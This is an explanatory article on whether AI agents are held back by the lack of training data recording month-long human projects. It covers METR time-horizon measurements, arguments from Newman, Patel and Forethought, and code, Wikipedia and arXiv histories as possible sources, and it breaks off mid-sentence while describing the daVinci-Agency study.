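# Scarcity of training data recording multi-week human projects

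## What do AI models learn from, and what would a record of a long project contain?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from finished text and code. People publish papers, books and programs, but seldom a record of the weeks of work behind them. Companies now run these models as agents that use software tools to work through tasks step by step, and the length of these tasks has grown from minutes to hours. Some researchers and forecasters argue that agents will not complete month-long work reliably while there are so few records of how people carry out projects of that length. Evaluating this argument requires knowing how models learn from data and how far current agents are from completing a month of work.

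### How training works

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage draws a different signal from its data.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers feed the model web pages, books and code, cut into tokens (units of about three quarters of an English word). At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text itself therefore provides the training signal, with one correction per token. Developers track progress by perplexity, which falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to the actual next tokens. A model that typically gives the actual next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. This procedure does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones, and it cannot use paragraphs that authors deleted before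 publication.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers select examples of the behaviour they want, such as a worked solution to a programming problem, and train the model to reproduce them. The arithmetic is much the same as in pretraining, but the data is chosen for this purpose. The model learns from the difference between what it would have done and what the example shows.

A model can learn by reinforcement learning without examples to copy. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. This happens in a training environment, which is a simulated workspace with tasks and an automatic grader. Specialist firms now sell these environments. For a software repair, the grader can be a set of tests, in which those that failed before must now pass and those that passed must still pass. A long attempt may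 give the model only a single pass or fail to learn from.

The later stages of training matter a good deal. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal perplexity figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart, and concluded that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. This is plausible but not established, because OpenAI acknowledges that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3.

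### Trajectories, finished artifacts and project records

Agents need training examples that record attempts at tasks. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training coding agents cheaply, uses the word "rollout" for one complete attempt by an agent at a task. The trajectory is the sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in that attempt. The attempt ends with a patch, a line-by-line list of additions to the code and deletions from it. A patch can be a few lines long, but its trajectory is often 32,000 tokens or more, roughly 24,000 words.

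People have trajectories too, but hardly anyone writes them down. People normally keep only the finished product of a project, such as a published paper, a book or a released program.

A project record is an ordered account of one project lasting weeks or more, including its intermediate decisions, failed attempts and revisions. It can be much coarser than a trajectory. A laboratory notebook with a few candid lines for each day would qualify, but a complete screen recording of one afternoon's debugging would be too short.

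The steps taken in a project may be useful training data even when the finished result is available. Shen and colleagues argue that a trajectory's value for training lies more in the skills it demonstrates, such as interpreting an instruction and navigating a codebase, than in a fully correct final patch. As some evidence for this, they found that checking the final patches more strictly made almost no difference to the agents they trained, at the scales they tested. But they capped their rollouts at 115 steps, and mistakes that are harmless in a task of that length might cause serious problems in a four-week project.

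### A four-week project, day by day

The project below is invented, but its pattern follows a remark in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes its measurements. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts.

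An engineer has twenty working days to stop an open-source package, which reads files from weather stations, from crashing on large archives.

| Day | What happened | What survives in the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer reproduces the crash on a 40-gigabyte archive. Smaller archives load without trouble. | A line in the release notes: "Fixes crash on large archives." |
| 2–4 | She suspects that the file reader fails to release memory. Three days of measurement show its memory use to be flat. The hypothesis is wrong. | Nothing |
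| 5 | She finds that memory grows later, when the package merges the data of all stations at once. | New merging code, from which a reader could guess the cause |
| 6–9 | She builds a version that stores partial results in a database on disk. It works, and runs six times slower. | Nothing |
| 10 | After talking to a colleague she abandons the database and decides to process the archive in slices of time. | The slices, with no mention of the alternative |
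| 11–13 | She writes the new version. Readings that fall exactly between two slices count twice, and she corrects this. | One extra condition and one test |
| 14 | A large user writes in: the output must keep its old order. Nobody had stated this requirement. | A setting with one line of documentation |
| 15–17 | The slices make the old order hard to restore. She discards half the code of days 11–13 and adds an index. | The index |
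| 18 | The big archive loads. A second fault appears, in damaged files, which the crash had hidden until now. | A second line in the release notes |
| 19 | She measures a slowdown on old machines and decides that it is not worth a fix. | A "known limitation" |
| 20 | A colleague reviews the code and she publishes it. | The code |

Seven of the twenty days, those that went into the imaginary memory fault and the disk database, leave no mark at all on the release. Another engineer who reads the published code can learn that the package works in slices. He cannot learn from it that a database also works and is six times slower, and he may well spend four days finding out. (Many open-source projects publish their successive versions as well as the final one, and how much of the path those preserve is a question of its own.)

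A model pretrained on the release is corrected once for each token of final code. With a record of day 4, it would also have to predict that the engineer, faced with a flat memory graph, drops her favourite hypothesis and looks elsewhere. Her choice of slices on day 10 was sensible given what she knew then, but it caused problems on day 14. A learner, human or machine, can tell bad judgment from bad luck only if the record separates the two dates.

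### How METR measures the length of task an agent can do

The most widely cited measure of how long a task AI agents can handle is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the working time a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's method.

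METR assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all scored automatically. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The timing took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. For 21 tasks, METR had to use researchers' estimates instead.

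Next they ran each agent about eight times on every task, marked each run a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and p is the agent's chance of success. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

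The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. A long list of short problems does not count as a long task, because it could be split among many workers. The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

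Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time, doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026 and put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, at about one hour. Measuring a horizon requires enough tasks that the model fails, and even the enlarged set had relatively few that the newest models could not do. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

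On 20 November 2026 METR published a new round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new set includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

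Outside statisticians have tested the reliability of METR's time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon therefore rises from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to thirty minutes, equal multiples are about equally hard to achieve, which gives some support for measuring progress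 in doublings.

### From sixteen hours to a month

METR counts a month as 167 working hours. The invented project, at twenty days of eight hours, takes 160. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because a new employee begins to be useful after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might pick up the context of a job as a person does.

Going from 16 hours to 167 is a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. That would take about two years at seven months per doubling, or about fourteen months at the four-month pace that Newsroom America reports. Both estimates assume that the trend continues through lengths the May measurement could not reach, and the argument about missing project records is a reason to doubt that. If ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 applied in full, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours instead of 16, and the gap anywhere from 4.5-fold to 24-fold.

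The gap widens when models must succeed more reliably. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam puts Mythos Preview's time horizon at about four hours when the required success rate is 80%. That is a quarter of its horizon at 50%, which makes β in the formula equal to 1 (with natural logarithms), so the odds of success are h divided by t. On a 167-hour task the odds are 16 to 167, a success rate of about 9%. This is a rough extrapolation from a lower bound, and newer models do better. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

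Figures from daily work inside AI companies are far lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam calculates from such data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

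| Measurement | Task length | Factor to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50% success (METR) | about 1 hour | 167 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, 50% (METR) | at least 16 hours | at most 10.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% (Naam) | about 4 hours | 42 |
| Strongest models, late 2026 (Todd's estimate) | 30–40 hours | 4–6 |
| OpenAI's own research tasks, 46% (OpenAI) | 2–4 hours | 42–84 |
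| OpenAI's own research tasks, 80% (Naam) | 16 minutes | about 630 |

Part of the disagreement comes from whose hours are counted. METR times people who are new to the problem, more like freelance contractors than established staff. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of METR's own pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review), the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If that ratio held for long work, which is very uncertain, a maintainer might finish METR's month-long task in 9 to 33 hours. Naam's gap between benchmark and workplace is more than thirtyfold, so familiarity with the code cannot account for all of it.

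The tasks are also tidier than most projects. METR specifies each one in advance and scores it automatically, so no user adds requirements partway through. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But performance improved about as fast on the messy tasks as on the tidy ones.

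## Why might missing project records hold AI agents back?

Extending METR's trend from sixteen hours to a month assumes that whatever drives it will not run out. Training data is one thing that might. The argument that it will has three premises:

1. To work reliably on projects lasting months, a model must train on trajectories of comparable length and kind.
2. Public data holds almost no such trajectories.
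3. Nothing else that developers can obtain or make is a good enough substitute.

If all three are true, agents will stay unreliable at month-long work until someone collects or creates many project records. This would delay agents rather than limit them permanently, since companies can always pay people to keep records.

The effect of the shortage depends on which premise is false. If models can learn long work from short examples, the shortage is real but harmless. If public archives hold more than people suppose, developers mainly have to find and clean the records. If a substitute for the records works, developers will have to spend money and computing time, possibly a great deal of both, but the shortage probably won't delay them by many years.

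### Books, but not the writing of them

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman set out the core of the argument in *Process vs. Product*, an essay written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model. He pointed out that developers train models on finished books and working code, without showing them the writing and debugging. Models can learn the capital of France or the structure of an English sentence quite well from finished text, but procedures are harder to learn that way. Schoolchildren learn long multiplication by watching a teacher demonstrate the method and then practising it, rather than by studying a list of correct products. GPT-4 failed to multiply 3523 by 5573 in all ten of Newman's attempts.

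Finished text also doesn't show the steps of a project. A language model's basic step is to add a word to the end of the text. A textbook writer adds words too, but she may notice in chapter four that her explanation depends on an idea planned for chapter nine, and go back to the outline. Newman doubted that a model could get around this by planning first and then writing each chapter separately, because on difficult work the need to change the plan appears only after the work has started.

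In one attempt to train on the steps of the work, Google built a tool for its programmers by training a model on the sequence of edits they made to their code. Given a blank file, the model first wrote a bare working program and then added functions one by one, much as a programmer would. But the log recorded only edits, so the training data left out the time programmers spent thinking, looking things up and running the program to see what happened.

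Newman named three developments that would prove him wrong. Researchers might find a way for models to learn from little data, as people do. Models might become able to reason through a long task step by step, though he thought this would still require training specific to that task. Or models might train on so many finished products that they could produce a textbook by something like pattern matching.

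His forecast has held up only in part. He called language models a side track, but models trained to reason at length now complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. Much of that progress did come from the kind of task-specific practice he said they would need.

### Does long work have to be learned from long examples?

The version of the argument about months-long projects emerged in 2025 in response to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a superhuman AI programmer arrives by March 2027. In the scenario, companies pay people to record themselves doing long tasks, so its critics were disputing how many recordings companies would need and how soon they could get them.

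The critics argue by analogy that a model trained only on disconnected three-word phrases will not learn to write a 300-word paragraph, because the phrases don't show how the parts of a paragraph connect. Similarly, a model trained on samples of a few thousand tokens may never learn to connect a decision on day 10 of a project with the trouble it causes on day 14.

The critics want project records, sometimes called workflow data. They compare a dataset of finished research papers with one that also includes the earlier papers each author drew on. A model trained on the first can learn that a literature review shapes the experiment that follows it, while a model trained on the second can also learn how earlier experiments prompt new ones. The example is weaker than it looks because the second dataset still contains only finished papers, so it shows which studies led to which but not the experiments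 that failed in between.

The analogy with phrases also has a problem. An hour of debugging contains a guess, a test and a change of mind, all of which recur in a month of debugging, so it is not a disconnected fragment. METR's time horizons rose from two seconds to at least sixteen hours without matching growth in public records of sixteen-hour tasks. This suggests skills learned on shorter tasks carry over to longer ones to some degree, though companies may have bought or generated long trajectories privately.

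Human experience gives some support to the idea that AI agents need long examples, and much less to the idea that they need many. People who run research projects well have usually run a few before, and students who have only written three-paragraph essays struggle with their first long paper. But people need only a few attempts, and some manage a larger project than any they have done before by learning as they go.

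A more modest claim is that models do worse on long tasks because developers train them on more short tasks than long ones. Short tasks are easier to make, and far more of them fit into a given computing budget. One ten-million-token attempt at a long task uses as much text as about 300 of the 32,000-token software repairs described by Shen and colleagues. This explanation is plausible, but there are others, and project records would help with some of them more than others.

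| Why agents might fail on long tasks | Would project records help? |
|---|---|
| Long tasks depend more on judgment, which is hard to score | Probably, if the records show each decision and how it turned out |
| Long tasks need more specialist know-how | Only records from that specialty |
| Every step carries a small risk of failure | Not much |
| The agent moves far from anything it saw in training, and its own early mistakes make later ones more likely | Yes, especially records of people recovering from mistakes |
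| The agent manages time and computing power badly | Probably, if the records carry dates and show when people gave up on an approach |

The risk of failure at each step cannot fully explain why AI agents struggle with long projects, because their measured failure rate falls as a task goes on. People give this explanation most readily, and the risk does add up over many steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and can never recover from an error will finish a hundred steps only 37% of the time. But if accumulated errors were the main problem, developers would do better to make agents more careful, or better at checking their work, than to look for records of month-long projects.

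### Does public data hold almost none?

The blogger willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text. Little of that text records multi-week projects. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes three kinds of data shortage: quantity (more of what developers already have), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (skills that the data does not show at all). One of its examples of a coverage gap is a dataset that contains finished financial models in Excel but not the steps of building them. Missing project records are the same kind of gap, and adding more web pages would not fill it.

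The policy researcher Tom Reed argues more broadly in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that for most tasks, the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of anyone carrying out the steps. Training a model on this material is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He suggests a home test with Dominion, a popular card game with plenty of written strategy advice. Claude writes fluently about the game but plays it rather badly. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is what the programmer is making.

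If Reed is right, better learning methods will not help much where data is missing altogether, because even a model that learns a thousand times more from each example learns nothing from zero examples. But some records of project work do exist, since people who write about projects often describe some of their decisions, and software developers save many intermediate versions of their work.

The number of project records matters for training, rather than their share of public data. If the internet held 100,000 usable project records of a million tokens each, they would make up only about 0.03% of 300 trillion tokens of public data. It would still be fair to say that "almost none" of the data records such projects, yet there might be enough to train on. Finding out how many records the public archives hold, and how complete they are, requires checking each archive.

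### Could something else stand in?

Sceptics doubt that records written by AI models could replace the missing human ones. They argue that models cannot yet carry out month-long projects reliably, so they cannot produce good examples of them, and that models need such examples to become reliable.

Forethought gives two reasons to think developers can get past the shortage of human project records. It is often easier to construct a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, so developers can train models on problems beyond what any demonstration shows. A model can also spend a long time thinking to write a better demonstration than it would at its normal pace, and the next model can learn from that. Forethought acknowledges that AI-written data is often less effective for training than human data. Both reasons apply best to work that is easy to check, such as whether a program runs,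 and less well to judgments such as whether abandoning a database on day 10 of a project was the right decision.

Filming people at work is one alternative, but current methods cannot use raw recordings of experts without a lot of preparation, according to Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds training environments. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, he said that expert labour already limits how fast his company can build environments. McIntyre has some interest in this view because his company sells those environments, but it fits the general problem that a screen recording does not show why people did what they did.

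Reinforcement learning needs no records to copy, but willdepue warns that developers are quickly running out of hard tasks for it.

### How much data does a new skill take?

Even if all three premises are true, the length of the delay depends on how many project records a model needs. The critics of *AI 2027* have put the delay at anything from a few years to several decades. To see why the range is so wide, suppose that 1,000 people each record one month-long project after another. If a model needs 10,000 records, they will finish in ten months. If it needs a million, they will take 83 years, and even 20,000 people would take more than four. With six-month projects, collecting the records would take six times as long.

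It is unknown how many project records AI agents would need. Companies might be able to assemble them from old files, or they might have to collect new ones. Records from badly run projects might teach bad habits. Records of coding projects might not help with a clinical trial or a legal case, and a model that had mastered six-month projects might need more records before it could manage five-year ones.

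In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives reasons to think AI agents would need many project records. He argues that AI models have improved mostly because developers gave them more and better data, and that there is little sign of models learning more from each example. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. He doesn't think evolution explains the difference, because the human genome is about three gigabytes, far too small to hold the equivalent of a trained model's contents. He adds that companies need hundreds of human experts for each skill they want a model to learn, even for turning old documents into polished Word files.

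Larger models learn more from each token, so one might hope that size will close the gap. Patel answers with a formula from the Chinchilla paper, DeepMind's study of how model size and data affect performance. It predicts a model's loss L (its average prediction error, where lower is better) from the number of parameters N (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of training tokens D:

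L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. When developers split a budget optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large without making the model worse. Developers could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel estimates a factor of around ten, but the gap he is trying to explain is at least in the thousands. The formula covers only pretraining, not how efficiently a model learns from reinforcement learning or from material in its context window.

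Patel has weaker evidence for his claim that data drives progress. He notes that freely downloadable models trail the best proprietary ones by only about four months. He argues that this is because competitors can copy data by collecting a model's outputs, but can't copy training tricks as easily. However, published research, staff who change employers and cheaper computing would also help competitors catch up.

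Patel thinks AI may enter the workplace even if it learns inefficiently, because a company can train a model once, at enormous expense, and spread the cost over billions of uses. This makes it worth paying to train models on common tasks. He doubts that this will be enough for jobs such as software engineering, where people regularly meet problems unlike any in the training data.

### Why Forethought expects a delay but not a wall

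Forethought agrees that today's models need a great deal of data, but argues that AI systems would invent better ways of learning during an intelligence explosion, a period in which they improve themselves faster and faster. The learning method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is poor at Go. A method that AI researchers develop on digital tasks could likewise carry over to jobs the models have never seen, and the models would then need roughly as much data as a person does. Forethought estimates that, with full cooperation, 1,000 people in each job could record 300 years of experience within four months by capturing their screens and surroundings.

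That estimate is less reassuring for long projects than for daily tasks. Three hundred years of experience gathered in four months contains at most about 4,000 month-long projects and no complete six-month project. That much experience would be ample for a learner as efficient as a person, but perhaps far too little for one as inefficient as Patel describes.

Forethought also expects data problems to slow the explosion without stopping its acceleration. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and a shortage of data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each is still faster than the one before. The author would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

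All of this begins only after AI systems can do AI research about as well as people can. Forethought concedes that data bottlenecks might cause a significant delay before then. There is plenty of code to learn from but much less data showing good research judgment, and skills learned by reinforcement learning still seem to transfer only to a limited extent. Reed also points to limited transfer, citing Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Mechanize describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed thinks companies would not need to fix failures one at a time if skills transferred easily.

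The two sides are closer than the Forethought report's title suggests. Both accept that current models learn inefficiently and generalise imperfectly, but they disagree about whether models with those weaknesses can do the research needed to remove them. Transformer reports that optimists expect transformation to begin within months of AI taking over AI research, while sceptics think in terms of five years, twenty or longer.

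### What each side predicts

The argument that missing project records hold AI agents back leads to different predictions than the view that skills learned on shorter tasks will carry over to longer ones.

| What to watch | If models need long records | If skills from shorter tasks carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons between 16 and 167 hours | Growth slows, except for developers who obtain long records | Growth continues at about the same pace |
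| Fields with few records of any kind | Agents stay weak at long projects there, even after they master long coding projects | Long projects improve there too, after some lag |
| Training with project records added | A marked gain on long tasks and little on short ones | Small gains at every length |
| Tasks longer than any in training | Reliability drops sharply | Reliability declines gradually |

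Patel predicts that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote, largely because AI will make them more useful. That would be consistent with agents handling many common tasks while people still run the projects, though demand could also rise for other reasons.

Evidence since 2025 supports those who expected progress to continue. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, reported that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Its forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated programmer would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

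AI agents' time horizons have not reached a month yet, and their growth so far is weak evidence about what caused it. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer, and they disclose little about what they buy. A company's horizon could keep doubling because it bought several thousand project records or because its models never needed any.

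## What do code, wiki and preprint histories record of a project?

Any public records of projects are most likely to be in archives that keep old versions as well as the current one. Three large examples, all open to anyone, are software version histories, Wikipedia's revision histories, and the successive versions of papers on arXiv, where scientists post preprints, usually before peer review.

### Software histories

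Programmers keep their code under version control, nearly always with Git. When a programmer commits her work, Git stores the state of the files, her name, the time, a link to the previous commit and a short message. She chooses when to commit, so the gap between two commits may be ten minutes or two weeks. On GitHub, the largest host for such projects, she can open a pull request, which also records a description, the reviewers' comments and automatic test results.

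Software Heritage (2026), which collects public source code, holds more than 27 billion distinct files from 421 million projects. GitHub logged 34.3 billion commits and 1.3 billion merged pull requests, including those in private projects, in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

Few of these projects have long histories. *The Ground Is Shifting* (Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu, 2026) reports 341,397 public projects with more than 1,000 commits in World of Code, another large archive. That is fewer than one for every thousand projects in Software Heritage, but it would still be plenty if models needed 10,000 project records and most of these histories were good.

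How well a code history records a project depends partly on how the team merges its pull requests. *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests* (2021) describes the three options on GitHub. An ordinary merge keeps every commit, a squash merge combines them into one, and a rebase rewrites them on top of the main version of the code and lets the developer drop unwanted history.

Squashing has become more common. Bock and colleagues found at least one squash merge in 39% of the large projects in 2025, up from 18% in 2016. Their method misses projects that have changed GitHub's standard message format, but it counts projects that squashed only once. In eight popular projects that squash at least some of their pull requests, including Microsoft's code editor VS Code, merged pull requests averaged 2.6 to 7.3 commits, depending on the project. Between 35% and 65% of each project's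 merged pull requests had more than one commit, so squashing them would lose intermediate steps.

GitHub still lists a pull request's original commits after squashing them, which is how Bock and colleagues could count them. But an AI developer who copies only the main branch gets the squashed history, and has to collect the pull requests separately to recover the original commits.

### A week on a design that failed

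The engineer in the invented weather-station project spent days 6 to 9 on a disk database and abandoned it on day 10. Suppose she works on GitHub and her project squashes every pull request.

| Day | What she does | What her database pull request keeps | What the main version keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Commits a first layout for the database | The commit | Nothing |
| 7 | Tries a different database library, finds that it won't install on older machines, and deletes it without committing | Nothing | Nothing |
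| 8 | Gets the design working and opens a draft pull request so that a colleague can look | Four more commits and a description | Nothing |
| 9 | Times the new version at six times slower than the old one, and tries writing in larger batches, which barely helps | One commit: "try bigger batches" | Nothing |
| 10 | Talks to her colleague on the phone for twenty minutes, closes the pull request and deletes the branch | A comment: "Closing, too slow" | Nothing |
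| 20 | Merges the version that works in slices, from a second pull request | Nothing new | One commit: "Process archives in time slices" |

The main version of the code has a single commit, dated day 20. The closed pull request records much more, including that she built a database and abandoned it because it was too slow. It leaves out the measurement, the library that failed to install and everything the two of them considered on the phone. A model could only guess at those from the finished code.

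This project also left a fuller public record than many do. Many programmers open a pull request only when the code works, and then deleting the branch removes the whole week's work from public view. If she had reused the same pull request for the slices, she might have overwritten the database commits. GitHub would then show that she had replaced commits, but would no longer list the old ones with the rest.

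People are also writing a smaller share of new histories. EconoTimes reports that more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026 began with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Bock and colleagues point out that a function written by an AI assistant looks the same in the history as one that a person typed. An agent can also produce a tidy sequence of commits, with plausible times and messages, that doesn't record any person's work. Histories from before 2025 may therefore be better records of human projects, but their number is fixed.

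In July 2026 GitHub introduced stacked pull requests, which let a developer split a large change into small ones that build on each other. More than 264,000 people had used them by September, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of GitHub's annual report. A stack records which change depends on which, though developers often arrange it after the work is done.

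### Wikipedia revisions and talk pages

Wikipedia saves the full text of an article each time an editor publishes a change, along with the time, the editor's name or IP address, and an optional note on the reason. Each article also has a talk page, where editors argue about what it should contain. The English edition has more than seven million articles and well over a billion saved edits, and anyone can download the complete history.

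Wikipedia's histories preserve disagreements between contributors, which software histories usually lose. When one editor deletes another's paragraph, both versions stay in the public record, often with a note explaining the deletion. A reader can follow a dispute over one sentence through twenty reversals and see which argument won.

A wiki article's history rarely records a project. Hundreds of people may each spend a few minutes on the article over fifteen years, without a plan or a deadline. An editor who drafts a long rewrite in a word processor saves it as one enormous edit, so the history loses the intermediate drafts, as it does in a squash merge. It also omits the books she read and rejected, and any conversations in chat groups or by email. When administrators delete an article, its history disappears from public view as well.

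Articles nominated for "featured" status, Wikipedia's highest quality grade, come closer to recording a whole project. One or two people often spend weeks preparing such an article. Reviewers then list their objections on a public page and the nominators answer them one by one, while the article's history shows each change. However, English Wikipedia has only several thousand featured articles, and they cover one kind of project, summarising published sources.

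### Successive versions of preprints

arXiv has roughly three million preprints. When authors replace a paper, the server keeps the earlier version and the dates of both. The usual interval is months. Authors might post one version when they submit the paper to a journal and another after the reviewers have asked for changes, and many papers never get a second version at all.

By the time the first version of a preprint appears, most of the project is over. The authors have chosen the question, run the experiments and dropped the ones that failed. Differences between versions show changes from the last stage, such as an added experiment, a weaker claim or a corrected proof. The reviewers' reports that explain these changes are usually private, although some conferences publish theirs.

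Preprint histories preserve some dead ends. When an author withdraws a paper because of a fatal error, arXiv keeps the earlier versions and a withdrawal comment, which may name the step that failed. arXiv also distributes the typesetting files for most papers, and authors sometimes leave deleted paragraphs in them as comments that don't print. These fragments record abandoned ideas, but they seldom have dates, and nobody could follow a year's research from them.

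### Training on the steps

Google records its own programmers' work in much more detail than any public archive records anyone's. Google's *Safely repairing broken builds with ML* describes systems that store a snapshot every time a programmer saves a file and a log every time she builds the program. On day 7 of the invented project, these systems would have recorded that the library wouldn't install.

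Maniatis and Tarlow (2023), in *Large sequence models for software development activities*, used these logs to train DIDACT, the Google tool that Newman's essay discussed. Besides edits, the logs contain compiler errors, test results and reviewers' comments. DIDACT's developers turned them into examples that each contain the state of the code, an intent (such as a reviewer's comment or an error message) and the action the programmer took in response. A short command language describes the actions, so renaming a variable in dozens of places counts as one action.

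The order of events helped the model interpret the code. Suppose a programmer deletes one of a function's inputs while the rest of the code still refers to it. The code alone doesn't show whether the model should put the input back or remove the remaining references. The recent history shows that she deleted the input on purpose, so the model can remove the references.

Google built three internal tools on DIDACT, for repairing builds, responding to review comments and predicting tips, and Maniatis and Tarlow report enthusiastic feedback from thousands of developers. This is good evidence that records of work can teach individual steps, but it doesn't show whether they can teach whole projects, since each training example was a single activity and the longest demonstration was the model writing one file from scratch. Google has since said that it is still exploring these logs with newer models.

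Researchers outside Google have to rely on commits. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a code model from ByteDance, describes one of the larger attempts to train on them. The team collected 74 million commits from 140,000 well-maintained projects, each with at least 100 commits and 100 days of activity. For each commit, the model was given the message, an outline of the project and the five most relevant files, and was trained to predict which files would change and how. After cleaning, the data came to about 100 billion tokens.

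That is an average of about 700,000 tokens per project, a good length for a project record. But each commit became a separate example of about 1,350 tokens. The 74 million examples train a model to make the next change to a program without requiring it to keep track of why the previous change went wrong.

In *Learning to Commit* (2026), an agent works through a project's commits from oldest to newest. It attempts each change without seeing the real one, then compares the two. It writes notes on what it learns about the project's conventions and uses them on later changes to the same project. The notes help the agent write code that fits in with the code around it. They are less likely to teach it when to abandon a database, because it compares its attempts with commits that the developers kept.

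Much of the other work that researchers describe as training on the development process relies on records made by machines. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of AI systems that repair software, lists several models as trained on that process. One, Lingma SWE-GPT, learned from the way developers submit real code. Another, CWM, learned from logs of running Python programs and from agents working in code repositories. CWM's data shows a model what code does but not how a person managed the work.

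### Chains of pull requests

*daVinci-Agency* (February 2026) is the most direct attempt to turn public histories into training data for long tasks. It assumes that a series of pull requests on one feature resembles a long project, because later requests extend or fix earlier ones.

One study used nine open-source projects, including the scientific computing packages NumPy and SciPy, with 61,810 pull requests between them. It linked pull requests into chains using commit messages and review comments that explicitly mention an earlier pull request. For example, if pull request 21 refers to pull request 15 and continues its work, both go in the same chain, regardless of what happened between them. A language model then wrote 1,762 task descriptions, one per pull request, giving the purpose and the files involved but not the solution.

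An agent then worked through each chain in order. The agent was GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it started every stage from

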